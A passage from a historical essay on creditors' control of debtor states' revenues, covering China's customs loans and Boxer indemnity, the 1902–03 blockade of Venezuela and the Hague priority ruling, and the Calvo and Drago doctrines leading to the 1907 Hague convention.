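Until 1911 the foreign commissioner at each port assessed the duty a merchant owed but did not collect it. The merchant paid at a bank supervised by a Chinese official, the superintendent of customs, and brought the receipt to the commissioner, who then released the cargo. The superintendent forwarded the money to Beijing or wherever else the government directed. Hart's staff reported how much each port had collected, which made it difficult for a superintendent to hide money, but they could not spend or withhold it.

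This changed with the revolution that overthrew the Qing dynasty. In October 1911 provinces began to break away from Beijing, and foreign diplomats feared that whoever captured a port would keep its duties. Hart's successor, Francis Aglen, had his commissioners take charge of the receipts and send them to foreign banks in Shanghai. An agreement of January 1912 made the arrangement official. The banks paid the foreign creditors first, and the Chinese government could have any surplus only when the foreign ministers in Beijing agreed to release it.

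Before the revolution, foreign creditors relied on the Chinese government to pay them out of honestly assessed revenue. Afterwards the money went to the creditors' banks before it reached the government, much as Egypt's had under the Caisse. At the time of this change, China had not missed a payment on its customs loans, though it had fallen behind on an indemnity.

### Borrowing to pay Japan

The treaty that ended China's war with Japan in April 1895 set the indemnity at 200 million taels. Japan then demanded another 30 million for returning the Liaodong peninsula, which Russia, France and Germany had pressed it to give up. The total was more than ten times China's yearly customs revenue. China was to pay the main indemnity in eight instalments over seven years, with 5 per cent interest on the balance, but would owe no interest if it paid in full within three years.

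It met the earlier deadline with three foreign loans, all secured on the customs:

| Loan | Face value | Interest | Cash to China per £100 of bonds | Interest as a share of the cash | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1895, French and Russian banks | £15.8m | 4% | £94⅛ | 4.2% | 36 years |
| 1896, British and German banks | £16m | 5% | £94 | 5.3% | 36 years |
| 1898, British and German banks | £16m | 4½% | £83 | 5.4% | 45 years |

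China received about £43 million from the three loans and promised to repay nearly £48 million. The first loan was the cheapest because Russia guaranteed it, hoping to gain influence in Beijing. The second had the same main security and nearly the same issue price, but without a guarantee China paid about one percentage point more in interest. By 1898 customs revenue alone could not safely secure a third loan, so China also pledged the likin, an internal transit tax, from several districts along the Yangzi and put Hart in charge of collecting it.

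The two later contracts also required China to leave the customs administration unchanged until it had repaid the loans. The administration, which China could in theory have reorganised whenever it liked, thus became part of the security for a debt running to 1943. In 1898 China separately promised Britain that the Inspector General would be British as long as British trade with China exceeded every other country's.

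Level annual payments on the three loans come to about £2.6 million. At three shillings to the tael, that is 17.6 million taels, nearly four-fifths of the 22.5 million that the customs collected in 1898.

### The Boxer indemnity

In 1900 the Boxers, a popular movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the support of the Qing court. Eight powers sent an army, which took the city. Under the protocol of 7 September 1901, China owed them and several other governments 450 million taels, or £67.5 million. This time China gave the governments bonds instead of having a bank advance the money, and agreed to pay the whole sum, with 4 per cent interest, over 39 years.

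The protocol kept the early payments low and raised them in steps:

| Years | Yearly payment (million taels) | Total for the period (million taels) |
|---|---|---|
| 1902–1910 | 18.83 | 169.5 |
| 1911–1914 | 19.90 | 79.6 |
| 1915 | 23.28 | 23.3 |
| 1916–1931 | 24.48 | 391.7 |
| 1932–1940 | 35.35 | 318.2 |
| **All 39 years** | | **982.2** |

Interest on 450 million taels at 4 per cent is 18 million a year, so the first payment of 18.83 million reduced the debt by only 0.83 million. After nine years China would have paid 169 million taels and still owed 441 million. Equal instalments would have been about 23 million a year, or 896 million in all. The smaller early payments added about 86 million taels to the total, but China might not have managed equal instalments in the early years.

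The protocol set the debt in gold, counting each silver tael as three shillings, but silver soon fell. In 1902 a tael was worth only about 2s 7d, and at that rate the payment of 18.83 million taels cost China 21.9 million. The Chinese government argued that it owed a sum in silver, but the powers rejected this, and in 1905 China paid 8 million taels to settle the shortfall.

The powers secured the indemnity on the remaining customs revenue, the salt tax and the native customs, which taxed trade carried by Chinese junks. Hart's service took over the native customs at the treaty ports. The powers also let China raise its import duties to a true 5 per cent, because rising prices had eroded duties set as fixed sums. Even so, payments on the indemnity and the three older loans came to about 36 million taels a year, while the maritime customs brought in about 30 million in 1902. Beijing made the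 provinces supply the difference, which they raised by taxing land, salt and whatever else they could.

China never paid the full 982 million taels. The United States returned part of its share from 1908, on the understanding that the money would educate Chinese students, and gave up the rest in 1924. China stopped paying Germany and Austria-Hungary when it declared war on them in 1917, and the Soviet government later renounced Russia's share, which was the largest. Some governments were willing to give money back, which suggests that their original claims were too high.

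### The loan of 1913 and the salt tax

The republic that replaced the Qing was almost bankrupt. Its president, Yuan Shikai, needed money to pay officials and disband troops, and a group of foreign banks offered a loan on condition that foreigners supervise the salt tax. President Woodrow Wilson withdrew American support for the group in March 1913 because he thought the terms came too close to interfering with China's independence. British, French, German, Russian and Japanese banks went ahead with the loan.

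Yuan signed the Reorganisation Loan in April without the approval of parliament, where his opponents in the Nationalist party were strong. The loan had a face value of £25 million, at 5 per cent interest over 47 years. China received only 84 per cent (£21 million), so it paid just under 6 per cent a year on the cash it received. About half of the cash paid existing debts and foreigners' claims. Yuan used some of the rest against the Nationalists, who rose against him that summer and lost. They believed the banks had financed his side in a civil war.

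The contract reorganised the salt tax under two chief inspectors, one Chinese and one foreign, with a similar pair in each district. Officials could not release salt until a trader had paid, and nobody could draw on the revenue without both chiefs' signatures. The first foreign chief was Sir Richard Dane, who had run the salt tax in British India. He replaced a complicated set of local charges with a simpler duty collected near the salt works, and revenue rose quickly. Customs receipts were rising too, and from 1917 they covered the payments on the Reorganisation Loan, which left more of the salt revenue for the Chinese government.

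Beijing soon lost control of that money. In the 1920s regional commanders seized salt revenue in one province after another. They had less success with the customs, which foreign navies protected. In December 1923 Sun Yat-sen, the Nationalist leader, threatened to take over the customs house in Canton and claim a share of the surplus. He wanted to stop the surplus going to his enemies in Beijing, but had not proposed to stop paying the foreign bondholders. Several powers sent warships to the harbour, and Sun backed down.

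### Whom did the Customs serve?

Chinese nationalists, and later most historians in the People's Republic, saw the Customs as an instrument of foreign domination. It enforced a tariff that China could not change, gave its best posts to foreigners and sent a growing share of its receipts abroad. The American historian John King Fairbank preferred the word "synarchy", meaning joint rule, and pointed out that the Qing had often governed through outsiders. Officials in Beijing found Hart useful because he told them things that provincial governors would not.

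Each view fits a different period better. Before 1895 China could spend most of the money that Hart's staff assessed, and much of it went on ships and guns for resisting foreigners. Hans van de Ven's history of the service describes how it became a debt collector in the years after the war with Japan. Hart did not seek that role, which the loan contracts gave him, but Aglen embraced it. From 1921 Aglen also managed a fund for China's domestic bonds, which gave Chinese bankers in Shanghai their own reason to keep a foreigner in charge. The Beijing government dismissed him in 1927 when he refused to collect new surtaxes that the powers had not approved.

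The Nationalists, who came to power in 1928, kept the customs service but negotiated the right to set their own tariff, raised duties sharply and moved the revenue from foreign banks to their own central bank. China kept paying interest on the loans secured on customs revenue until it suspended payment in 1939, when Japan held most of the ports. The last foreign Inspector General, the American Lester Little, resigned in 1950.

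## The blockade of Venezuela and the Hague ruling, 1902–1904

Venezuela's creditors used their own navies, whereas Greece's creditors had gained control of Greek revenue after an Ottoman army defeated the country. In December 1902 Britain, Germany and Italy seized Venezuela's warships and blockaded its ports. In February 1903 Venezuela agreed to set aside 30 per cent of the customs receipts of its two main ports for foreign claims. A tribunal at The Hague then ruled that the three countries that had used force could collect before those that had not.

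### What Venezuela owed

Most of Venezuela's foreign debt was in bonds. Morales (2026), in *Bloqueo Naval*, puts the external debt at 123.8 million bolivars, or almost £5 million, when General Cipriano Castro seized power in October 1899. British investors held the largest share. Government revenue had fallen from 48 million bolivars in 1896 to 27 million in 1899, as the price of coffee, the main export, collapsed.

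Railway companies also had claims, because Venezuela had guaranteed them a minimum return on their lines and could not keep up the payments. In 1896 it borrowed 50 million bolivars from the Disconto-Gesellschaft, a Berlin bank, to pay off what it owed them, which turned much of the railway debt into another loan. The same bank had financed the Great Venezuela Railway, the largest German investment in the country, so it had claims on Venezuela through both the loan and the railway.

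Foreign residents also wanted compensation for cattle, goods and buildings that soldiers and rebels had taken or destroyed in Venezuela's civil wars. *Italia y el bloqueo de Venezuela* (Fonzo, 2015) gives the first sums the three governments presented. Germany sought 1,718,815 bolivars for 22 people, Britain 36,401 for seven, and Italy 2,810,255 for 123 claims. Together these sums came to less than 4 per cent of the external debt, yet the governments pressed these claims hardest, in keeping with Palmerston's distinction between injuries and bad loans.

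### Castro's case for Venezuelan courts

Castro's decrees of April 1900 and January 1901 limited compensation to losses since May 1899 and sent all claims to a board of Venezuelans only. According to a report from the American legation, published by the Office of the Historian, the board received 725 claims for 16.4 million bolivars from Venezuelans and foreigners. It recognised 1.2 million, or about 7 per cent. Most of the Italian claimants never applied, because they did not trust the board.

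Castro argued that a foreigner who settled in Venezuela could not have privileges that its own citizens lacked. The same armies had robbed Venezuelans, who had no foreign government to press their claims. His government relied on the Argentine jurist Carlos Calvo's doctrine that foreigners must take such claims to the local courts. It could also cite its 1861 treaty with Italy, under which each country would compensate the other's citizens in a civil war on the same terms as its own. The creditors replied that Venezuelan courts were not independent of the government that owed the money, and the board's results did little to reassure them.

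Castro had another reason to resent foreign claimants. Several foreign companies, including the Great Venezuela Railway, supported a rebellion that a rich banker, Manuel Antonio Matos, began in November 1901. The creditor governments held back during 1902 because they expected Matos to win and then pay them. But Castro's troops beat him at La Victoria, near Caracas, that autumn.

Castro had also turned down a compromise. Germany proposed international arbitration in July 1901, and he refused.

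### The seizure of the fleet and the blockade

Britain and Germany agreed in November 1902 that neither would settle with Castro alone. Britain had recent grievances besides the debts, including the seizure of a British ship and Castro's failure to answer a long series of diplomatic notes. Fonzo thinks Britain mainly wanted to show the United States that it could still intervene in Latin America. Germany tried to keep Italy out, partly because only the Italian legation in Caracas had checked the Italian claims, and the Germans suspected the claims were inflated. Italy got in by promising to let British troops land in Italian Somalia.

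On 7 December the British and German envoys delivered their ultimatums and left Caracas for the coast. The Evening Post's *A Short-Dated Ultimatum* (1902) reported a 48-hour deadline and a demand for $34,000 in cash for each country, with a mixed tribunal to decide the remaining claims. On 9 December armed boats seized the Venezuelan warships at La Guaira, the port of Caracas. Venezuela's foreign minister, Baralt, protested in *Mr. Baralt to Mr. Bowen* (1902) that the notes had set no deadline and that his reply was already on its way.

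A government minister told the House of Commons on 11 December that the German commodore had sunk two captured ships (Hansard, 1902). Castro had British and German residents of Caracas arrested, and the American minister, Herbert Bowen, got them released. On 13 December British and German ships bombarded the forts at Puerto Cabello, after Venezuelans there boarded a British merchant ship and Britain received no apology. *The Venezuelan Trouble*, a press report from that week, says the firing lasted an hour and damaged the town.

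Castro still did not give in, so the allies declared a formal blockade on 20 December. British ships covered the coast from La Guaira eastward, and German ships covered the western ports. The British and Germans had fifteen ships between them, and Italy eventually sent three more. The Italian ships had so little to do that one stayed near La Guaira while a British cruiser enforced the blockade. The blockade also reduced the customs revenue that the creditors wanted.

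The blockade's only serious engagement took place at Fort San Carlos, which guarded the entrance to Lake Maracaibo in western Venezuela. German warships shelled the fort on 17 January 1903 and again on 21 January, the day settlement talks opened in Washington. The shelling angered the American public, and officials in Washington worried that it would disrupt the talks.

### Bowen's mediation

Once the ships were gone, Castro accepted the arbitration he had refused in 1901. On 23 December, Bowen reported that Venezuela would accept President Theodore Roosevelt as arbitrator and wanted Italy included (*Mr. Bowen to Mr. Hay*, 1902). Roosevelt preferred the new Permanent Court of Arbitration at The Hague, set up under an 1899 convention. On 24 December, his secretary of state, Hay, told Bowen to urge Venezuela "with special earnestness" to accept The Hague in principle (*Mr. Hay to Mr. Bowen*,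 1902).

A full arbitration would have taken too long while the blockade continued, so the two sides negotiated directly. Castro gave Bowen full powers to represent Venezuela. Bowen was already looking after the interests of British, German and Italian citizens in Caracas, and his own government, the United States, also had claims against Venezuela. A Venezuelan historian later called the American settlement a contract that one party made with itself, because Hay signed it for the United States and Bowen for Venezuela.

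### Did Roosevelt threaten Germany with war?

Years later Roosevelt said he had ended the crisis himself by sending a fleet and threatening Germany with war if its troops landed in Venezuela. In 1916 he boasted that he had frightened the Kaiser.

The historian Seward Livermore, whom Morales quotes, found that four American cruisers and two gunboats reached the island of Culebra, off Puerto Rico, on 5 November 1902. Four battleships followed, and 600 marines landed there. Fonzo counts about fifty American warships in the Caribbean under Admiral George Dewey. Roosevelt had grounds to suspect Germany, because American naval intelligence had learned that officers of the German cruiser *Vineta* had discussed sites for coaling stations with Castro. Roosevelt suspected that Germany wanted the island of Margarita as a base.

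But Dewey's ships were on exercises that the navy had planned well in advance. Roosevelt made no preparations for war with Germany and did not alert the Senate or the State, War and Navy Departments to the danger. The German navy had inspected Margarita in 1900 and judged it unsuitable.

Before the crisis, Roosevelt had not objected to the Europeans' plans. In 1901 he wrote that if a South American country misbehaved towards a European one, the European country should "spank it". The Theodore Roosevelt Center's *Venezuela Debt Crisis* confirms that he at first thought intervention justified. In November 1902 Hay told Britain and Germany that the United States would not object as long as they took no territory.

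Bowen denied Roosevelt's story in a 1919 article, and Fonzo finds the story unreliable. Bowen was not impartial, since Roosevelt had dismissed him from the diplomatic service in 1905. The shelling of Fort San Carlos also suggests that the Germans were not very frightened in January, although a threat against landing troops would not have ruled out firing from the sea.

American pressure very probably made Germany more willing to settle. The German ministers' caution is weak evidence that Roosevelt sent a secret ultimatum, because Dewey's battleships and American newspapers could have made them cautious without one.

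### The Washington protocols

On 13 February 1903 Bowen signed separate protocols with Britain, Germany and Italy, and the blockade ended within days. The UK Government's *Protocol between the United Kingdom and the United States of Venezuela* (1903) treated each kind of claim differently:

- Venezuela would pay about £5,500 at once for attacks on British ships and the mistreatment of their crews.
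- A mixed commission would decide the other claims, including those of the railway companies. Venezuela admitted liability in advance for injury to property and wrongful seizure, so in those cases the commission had only to establish what had happened and how much Venezuela owed.
- The bondholders received a promise that Venezuela would make a new arrangement for its external debt and say which revenues would pay for it.

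The bondholders thus had the largest claims and got the least definite terms.

To pay the claims before the commission, Venezuela assigned 30 per cent of the customs receipts of La Guaira and Puerto Cabello, in monthly payments from 1 March 1903. It kept its own customs officers, but if it failed to pay, Belgian officials would take over the customs at both ports until it had cleared the debt. In 2026, by contrast, the United States took custody of Venezuela's oil revenue.

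Britain also agreed to return the captured ships if Venezuela would cover Britain's liability in any lawsuits by their owners. One article of the agreement renewed an 1834 treaty in case the blockade had created a state of war and cancelled it.

Venezuela accepted part of Germany's and Italy's claims without any examination. It accepted the 1.7 million bolivars that Germany had first demanded and agreed to pay within five months. It also accepted Italy's 2.8 million, but promised only to pay most of it "within a reasonable time". The Italian ambassador had wanted the German terms, but he signed because his allies would not wait and Italy could not continue the blockade alone.

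Castro soon reduced the payments by opening two other ports, Tucacas and Cristóbal Colón, to foreign trade, which drew ships away from the two whose revenue he had to share. The negotiators had expected the 30 per cent share to yield about 483,000 bolivars a month, but Venezuela paid 403,000 in April 1903.

### What the mixed commissions awarded

Venezuela signed similar agreements with the other countries that had claims, and a mixed commission sat for each. In the British case, each government named one member, and Roosevelt named an umpire to decide when they disagreed. They were to judge by "absolute equity", without regard to technical objections or "the provisions of local legislation". Castro had risked war to have these claims decided under Venezuelan law, which the agreements now ruled out.

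The commissions nevertheless awarded foreigners much less than they claimed. Fonzo reports that they claimed 186.6 million bolivars in all and received 35.6 million, or 19 per cent. The table compares the awards by country, listed in *Mr. Bowen to Mr. Hay* (Bowen, 1904), with the sums claimed. The claims for Italy and the United States come from Fonzo, and those for France, Britain and Germany come from a Reuters report in the Evening Post's *Claims Against Venezuela* (1903). Reuters gave its figures in dollars, converted here at 5.2 bolivars to the dollar, and did not give separate figures for the countries marked with a dash.

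| Country | Claimed (million bolivars) | Awarded (million bolivars) | Share awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | – | 10.9 | – |
| Great Britain | 13 | 9.4 | 72% |
| Italy | 39.8 | 3.0 | 7% |
| France | 83 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Mexico | – | 2.6 | – |
| United States | over 80 | 2.3 | under 3% |
| Germany | 7.8 | 2.1 | 27% |
| Spain | – | 2.0 | – |
| Netherlands | – | 0.5 | – |
| Sweden and Norway | – | 0.2 | – |

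The French claim must be too high, since the French, American and Italian claims together exceed Fonzo's total for all countries. Bowen gives 5.8 million bolivars for Italy, evidently because he included the 2.8 million that Venezuela had accepted in the protocol.

The Italian cases show why the awards fell so far short of the claims. Martini & Co., a mining company whose partners included two former members of parliament, asked for 9.1 million bolivars. The umpire, the American lawyer Jackson Ralston, found that the company had counted some losses more than once, and he awarded it 443,000. Ralston also rejected claims for damage done by rebels, though some umpires on other commissions allowed them. Even the Italian chargé d'affaires in Caracas complained that many claimants exaggerated scandalously and swore false oaths.

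Other claimants had suffered terribly. Beatrice De Caro's husband kept a shop in Duaca. By her account, two government soldiers tried to rape her and her daughter-in-law, and her sons killed one of them. Other soldiers then looted the shop and publicly killed her husband when he would not say where his sons were. The commission awarded her 50,000 bolivars for his death and 1,000 for the looting.

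Ralston's commission granted about 7 per cent of what the Italians claimed, almost the same share as Castro's board had recognised. The comparison makes the board look fairer than it was, because the claimants probably exaggerated their claims more after the blockade. Still, Castro was right that most of the money claimed was not due. Italy did far better on its first 2.8 million bolivars of claims, which no commission examined.

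### The Hague award

The blockading powers then demanded payment ahead of the other creditors. Belgium, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Norway, and the United States wanted equal treatment. In agreements of 7 May 1903, the parties asked a tribunal at The Hague to decide whether Germany, Britain and Italy were "entitled to preferential or separate treatment in the payment of their claims". If they were not, the tribunal would divide the money among all the creditors.

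The tsar chose three arbitrators, none from a creditor country: Nikolai Muraviev, Russia's minister of justice; Heinrich Lammasch, a law professor in Vienna; and Friedrich Martens, the Russian lawyer who had remarked that the great powers never blockaded one another over such debts. On 22 February 1904 they ruled unanimously for the blockading powers.

The award, published as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Preferential Treatment of Claims of Blockading Powers Against Venezuela* (1904), does not say that using force earned the right to collect first. The arbitrators held that they had no competence to judge the military operations, and that nobody had asked them whether the allies had tried every peaceful means. They did note that Venezuela had refused arbitration since 1901. They based the ruling on what the parties had signed, said and failed to say:

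1. Venezuela had recognised the justice of the allies' claims in principle, but not that of the other countries' claims.
2. Britain and Germany had insisted on guarantees of payment throughout the talks. Bowen had accepted this without protest, and Venezuela had offered special guarantees to the allies alone.
3. Venezuela had not objected to the allies' demand for special security until the end of January 1903, and it had itself distinguished "allied" from "neutral" powers.
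4. The neutral powers had not protested either when the fighting stopped or immediately after the allies signed their protocols.
5. The allies had let other countries join the settlement, but this did not mean that they had given up their own privileged position.
6. The neutral powers could benefit from the situation that the blockade had created, but they gained no new rights from it. The rights they already had against Venezuela remained intact.

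The arbitrators also had to interpret Bowen's offer, on 23 January 1903, of security for "all claims". They decided that he could only have meant the allies' claims, since he was negotiating with the allies. Under the May agreements, however, the 30 per cent was for "the claims of all nations". The arbitrators reconciled the two by ruling that the other countries had a right to the money, but only after the allies had been paid.

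The obvious objection to this evidence of consent is that Venezuela was under blockade. It recognised the allies' claims and gave them special guarantees because they had taken its navy and closed its ports. Its failure to protest in those weeks is therefore weak evidence of what it would have freely agreed to. The arbitrators declined to judge the blockade, which allowed them to treat its results as an ordinary contract. The neutrals' silence is better evidence, but they had little time to react before the protocols were signed.

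The Spectator (1904) defended the decision on different grounds, arguing that the blockade had made Venezuela yield, so the countries that bore its risk and cost deserved to collect first. It also argued that submitting the question to The Hague answered the charge of rewarding "brute force". But the court's approval did not remove the incentive to use force, because the award still showed that creditors who sent warships could collect before those who waited. Argentina's foreign minister, Luis Drago, had already protested against armed debt collection during the blockade. In December 1904, Roosevelt claimed a right for the United States to intervene in the region's failing states, partly to keep European navies away.

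### What the priority was worth

By 30 June 1904 Venezuela had paid the blockading powers 6.9 million bolivars, according to Bowen, or 40 per cent of the 17.3 million he listed for them. The other countries had received nothing towards their 21.1 million. Over the sixteen months since March 1903, the payments averaged about 430,000 bolivars a month. If they had continued at that rate, the ruling would have changed the waiting times as follows:

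| | Blockading powers first | All creditors in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Blockading powers fully paid after | 40 months | 89 months |
| Other countries' first payment | after 40 months | first month |
| Other countries fully paid after | 89 months | 89 months |
| Average wait, blockading powers | 20 months | 45 months |
| Average wait, other countries | 65 months | 45 months |

On these figures, the blockading powers would have been paid off in the middle of 1906 and the others in the summer of 1910. Both groups would eventually have received their awards in full, so the only benefit of priority was earlier payment. At 5 per cent a year, and assuming the awards bore no interest, getting 17.3 million bolivars about two years sooner was worth some 1.8 million bolivars, or roughly £70,000. The Spectator called the sum involved "ridiculously small", and it would have covered little of the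 cost of keeping fifteen warships off Venezuela for two months. Belgium, which had the largest award and had sent no ships, would have waited more than three years for its first payment.

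## Attempts to outlaw debt collection by force: Calvo, Drago and the 1907 convention

The Hague tribunal of 1904 declined to judge whether Britain, Germany and Italy had the right to blockade Venezuela, and no treaty then covered the question. Two Argentine lawyers, Carlos Calvo and Luis Drago, had already proposed rules against collecting debts by force. In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague adopted a weaker rule proposed by the United States.

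| | Claims covered | What the rule forbade | What a creditor could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvo doctrine | All money claims by foreigners | Armed and diplomatic intervention | Sue in the debtor's courts |
| Drago doctrine | Public debt of American states | Armed intervention or occupation by a European power | Obtain a judgment or arbitration award and wait for payment |
| 1907 convention | Contract debts | Armed force, unless the debtor refused or obstructed arbitration | Offer arbitration, then use force if it failed |

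### Calvo and the local courts

Calvo held that sovereign states must be free from interference by other states. As Morales explains, he also held that foreigners have the same rights as nationals and must take their disputes to the local courts without asking their own governments for help. Under this rule, if soldiers looted a German merchant's shop in Caracas, he could sue as a Venezuelan could, and had to accept the result. Calvo condemned diplomatic pressure as well as force. According to *Resisting Intervention through Sovereign Debt* (Veçoso 2020), he applied his rule to every kind of money claim.

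European governments did not accept Calvo's doctrine as law, so Latin American governments tried to get the same result by contract. In a Calvo clause, a foreign company promises to use only the local courts in any dispute over its contract and gives up its right to ask for diplomatic protection. Several states, notably Mexico, wrote the idea into their constitutions. Western governments objected that such a promise had no effect. They followed Vattel in treating an injury to a citizen as an injury to his state, and argued that a citizen could not give away a right that belonged to his government.

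A Mexican–American claims commission ruled on the Calvo clause in 1926. The North American Dredging Company had agreed with the Mexican government that it would count as Mexican in everything concerning its work, and that no foreign diplomat could intervene. When a dispute arose, the company ignored the Mexican courts and had the United States bring its claim to the commission, relying on the commission's founding treaty, which excused claimants from going to local courts first.

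The commission upheld the clause and dismissed the claim, but it held that the company's promise covered only disputes over the contract. If the Mexican courts refused to hear the company or treated it with gross unfairness, that would be a denial of justice, and the United States could take up the case. Critics said the commission had failed to give full effect to its own treaty. Even so, the jurist John Dugard maintained in the International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2725th meeting* (2002) that nobody could seriously argue after the decision that the clause broke international law.

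Calvo had thus won only part of his argument. Foreigners who signed the clause had to try the local courts, but their governments could still complain that those courts were unfair, the same issue over which Castro and his creditors had disagreed.

### Drago's note

Calvo clauses suited contracts with dredging companies and railway builders, which negotiated directly with the host government. Investors who bought bonds in London did not negotiate with the government, and few would have wanted bonds that required them to take disputes to the debtor's courts.

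Drago addressed bonds in a note to Argentina's envoy in Washington on 29 December 1902, during the blockade of Venezuela. He set aside the injury claims and accepted that European governments had an undoubted right to protect their subjects from persecution or injustice. He asked the United States to recognise the principle that public debt cannot justify armed intervention by a European power in an American nation, still less the occupation of its soil (Drago, 1902, *Carta de Luis María Drago al embajador argentino en los Estados Unidos*).

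Drago argued that lenders knowingly accept the risk of default. They study a country's resources and record before they lend, charge weaker borrowers more, and know that creditors cannot seize a sovereign's property. Drago quoted Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, who thought a nation's contracts with individuals bound only its conscience. He also cited the Eleventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops foreigners from suing an American state in the federal courts. The example was shrewd because Mississippi had left its foreign bondholders unpaid for some sixty years, and no foreign government had blockaded it.

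Argentina allowed private parties to sue it in its own Supreme Court over contracts. Drago wrote that it would not give up the choice of when and how to pay if it lost, but he did not claim that a state could refuse to pay.

To show that force was unnecessary, he described how Argentina had resumed payment on its 1824 loan after thirty years and paid all the arrears, without any effort by its creditors. This account is too flattering, because Barings, the London bank that had issued the loan, sent an agent to Buenos Aires in the 1840s to press for payment. The delay also greatly reduced the value of the payments. At 5 per cent a year, £100 paid thirty years late is worth only £23 on the original due date.

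Drago's remaining argument was that collecting a loan by force could lead to conquest, because the foreign power would have to occupy territory and so replace or control the local government. European writers were recommending South America as a field for expansion, and Drago thought financial intervention was the easiest way to begin. Tunisia and Egypt, which he did not mention, had both gone from a debt commission to foreign occupation within about a dozen years. Venezuela was a poor example, since the allies obtained a share of its customs revenue without landing an army.

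Drago returned to the subject in his 1907 article on state loans. He argued that a European who loses money when a foreign company fails cannot expect his government to go to war for him, and that one who lends to a foreign government, perhaps in the hope of a greater profit, should not expect it either. A war would burden the bondholder's fellow citizens, who had no share in his gains. Drago added that bonds change hands so easily that a government might be fighting for investors who were not its own citizens.

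### Replies to Drago

Several critics said Drago had misunderstood the blockade. The Columbia Electronic Encyclopedia's *Drago, Luis María* (2025) says he apparently thought the Europeans were only collecting unpaid bonds. Desmond Platt, a British historian who worked from Foreign Office papers, argued in 1962 that bondholders had little to do with the blockade and that force was a lawful response to the mistreatment of British subjects and the destruction of their ships.

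The criticism is partly fair, because the allies pressed the injury claims hardest. But Drago began his note by recognising that the conflict concerned both injuries and unpaid debt, and he never denied that a state could protect its citizens from ill-treatment. Platt's case for the blockade therefore doesn't refute Drago's rule about bonds.

Lawyers also disputed whether bonds deserved a separate rule. Palmerston had seen no difference in principle between one unpaid citizen and many. Drago replied that a state issues bonds by its sovereign power, as it issues currency, whereas it buys goods or hires a builder much as a private person would. Courts in continental Europe used this distinction in immunity cases, though they often disagreed about where to draw it. Veçoso cites a later legal scholar's objection that common-law countries, including Britain, did not accept the distinction.

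The argument about risk is also incomplete, because although a high interest rate may compensate lenders for the chance of default, the rate they accept depends partly on how they expect their government to respond to one. Palmerston's policy left that response to the government's discretion, so lenders could not be sure of it. Drago's rule would have removed this uncertainty by ruling out force, but it would probably have made loans more expensive for some weak states.

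Some Latin Americans thought Drago conceded too much by relying on the Monroe Doctrine and opposing only European intervention. He said Argentina would not have protested in the same way on behalf of Tunisia or Turkey. Scarfi (2025), in *The faces of the Monroe doctrine in Latin America*, describes him as one of the jurists who tried to turn the doctrine from one country's declaration into an international principle. Roosevelt instead used it in 1904 to claim a right for the United States to intervene. Drago admitted that the American intervention in Santo Domingo in 1905 had impaired that country's sovereignty.

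### From Washington to The Hague

The United States politely turned Drago down. Hay neither accepted nor rejected his argument and referred him to Roosevelt's messages to Congress, in which Roosevelt objected only to Europeans taking territory. *A Golden Opportunity Missed* (1903), a report in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald, described Hay's answer as a statement that the Monroe Doctrine needed no strengthening.

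Lawyers received Drago's note more favorably. In April 1903 Calvo circulated it to members of the Institut de Droit International, a learned society he had helped to found. Friedrich Martens devoted a pamphlet to the note in 1904, the same year he and his fellow arbitrators gave the blockading powers priority.

The American republics discussed the question at their conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1906, but referred it to the coming peace conference at The Hague. European newspapers had been warning of the dangers of such a doctrine, and a declaration by debtors alone would have had little influence on lenders. Roosevelt was friendlier by then. He mentioned Drago in his message to Congress that December, and the American minister in Buenos Aires passed on Drago's thanks (Beaupre (1906), in *Letter from Arthur M. Beaupre to Elihu Root*).

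At The Hague, the American delegate General Horace Porter proposed requiring creditors to offer arbitration before using force. Britain and Germany supported his plan, which was considered less extreme than Drago's doctrine, according to Papers Past's *Hague Conference*. The Spectator (1907) reported that Porter unexpectedly demanded a vote. Delegates from the smaller countries then explained their opinions at length, and he appealed to the committee to vote without further delay. The sub-committee voted 37 to 7, according to a press despatch in Papers Past's *Peace Convention*. The full conference adopted the convention in October.

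### What the convention allowed

In the English text published by the Office of the Historian, the first article bans armed force for the recovery of "contract debts" that one government claims from another on behalf of its citizens. The ban ceases to apply in any of three situations:

1. The debtor refuses an offer of arbitration or does not reply to it.
2. The debtor accepts, then prevents agreement on a *compromis*, the document that sets out the question for the arbitrators and their powers.
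3. The debtor does not comply with the award.

Under the second article, the arbitrators decide whether the claim is valid, how much the debtor owes, and when and how it must pay, unless the parties agree otherwise. Drago had insisted that the debtor should choose when and how to pay. But arbitrators could give a bankrupt state time to recover, which a 48-hour naval ultimatum would not.

The convention does not define "contract debt" or mention bonds. On an ordinary reading, the term includes bonds, since a bond is a promise to pay. The convention does not restrict the use of force over injuries to foreigners or their property.

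Venezuela provides a test. Suppose that it and the three blockading powers had all ratified the convention before December 1902:

| Claim | Seizure of the fleet, 9 December | Continued blockade after Venezuela accepted arbitration, 23 December |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries, looted property and seized ships | Not restricted | Not restricted |
| German loan and railway debts | Allowed, if Germany's 1901 offer of arbitration covered them | Banned, unless Venezuela obstructed the arbitration |
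| Debts to British bondholders | Doubtful | Banned, unless Venezuela obstructed the arbitration |

Germany had the strongest case because Castro had refused its offer of arbitration in July 1901. The British case depended on the ultimatum of 7 December, which proposed a mixed tribunal for some claims but gave Venezuela two days to answer. The convention sets no minimum time for a reply. A lawyer for Venezuela could have argued that an offer open for only two days was not genuine, especially as Baralt said his answer was on its way.

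Had the convention been in force during the blockade of Venezuela, the allies could not have continued the blockade to collect contract debts once Venezuela agreed to arbitrate. They could still have continued it over the injury claims, which mattered most to them, so the convention would probably have changed their stated reasons more than their actions.

### Why debtors objected

Many Latin American governments disliked the treaty because it was meant to prevent force but specified when force was allowed. Drago's rule barred the use of force to collect on bonds in all cases, while Porter's gave a creditor a legal argument for sending ships if the debtor refused arbitration. Porter's rule formally applied to every country equally, but a small state with a claim on Britain would have been too weak to use the exceptions.

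The convention also let creditors go straight to arbitration without trying the local courts, contrary to Calvo's doctrine. The Dutch government's treaty database's *Convention respecting the limitation of the employment of force* records the resulting reservations, by which states limited what they accepted:

- Argentina would arbitrate ordinary contract disputes only after the foreigner had exhausted the local courts and suffered a denial of justice. It also declared that public loans could never justify military aggression or the occupation of territory in the Americas. It thus tried to restore both Calvo's rule and Drago's.
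- Colombia rejected force for debts of any kind and would arbitrate only after a final judgment by the debtor's courts.
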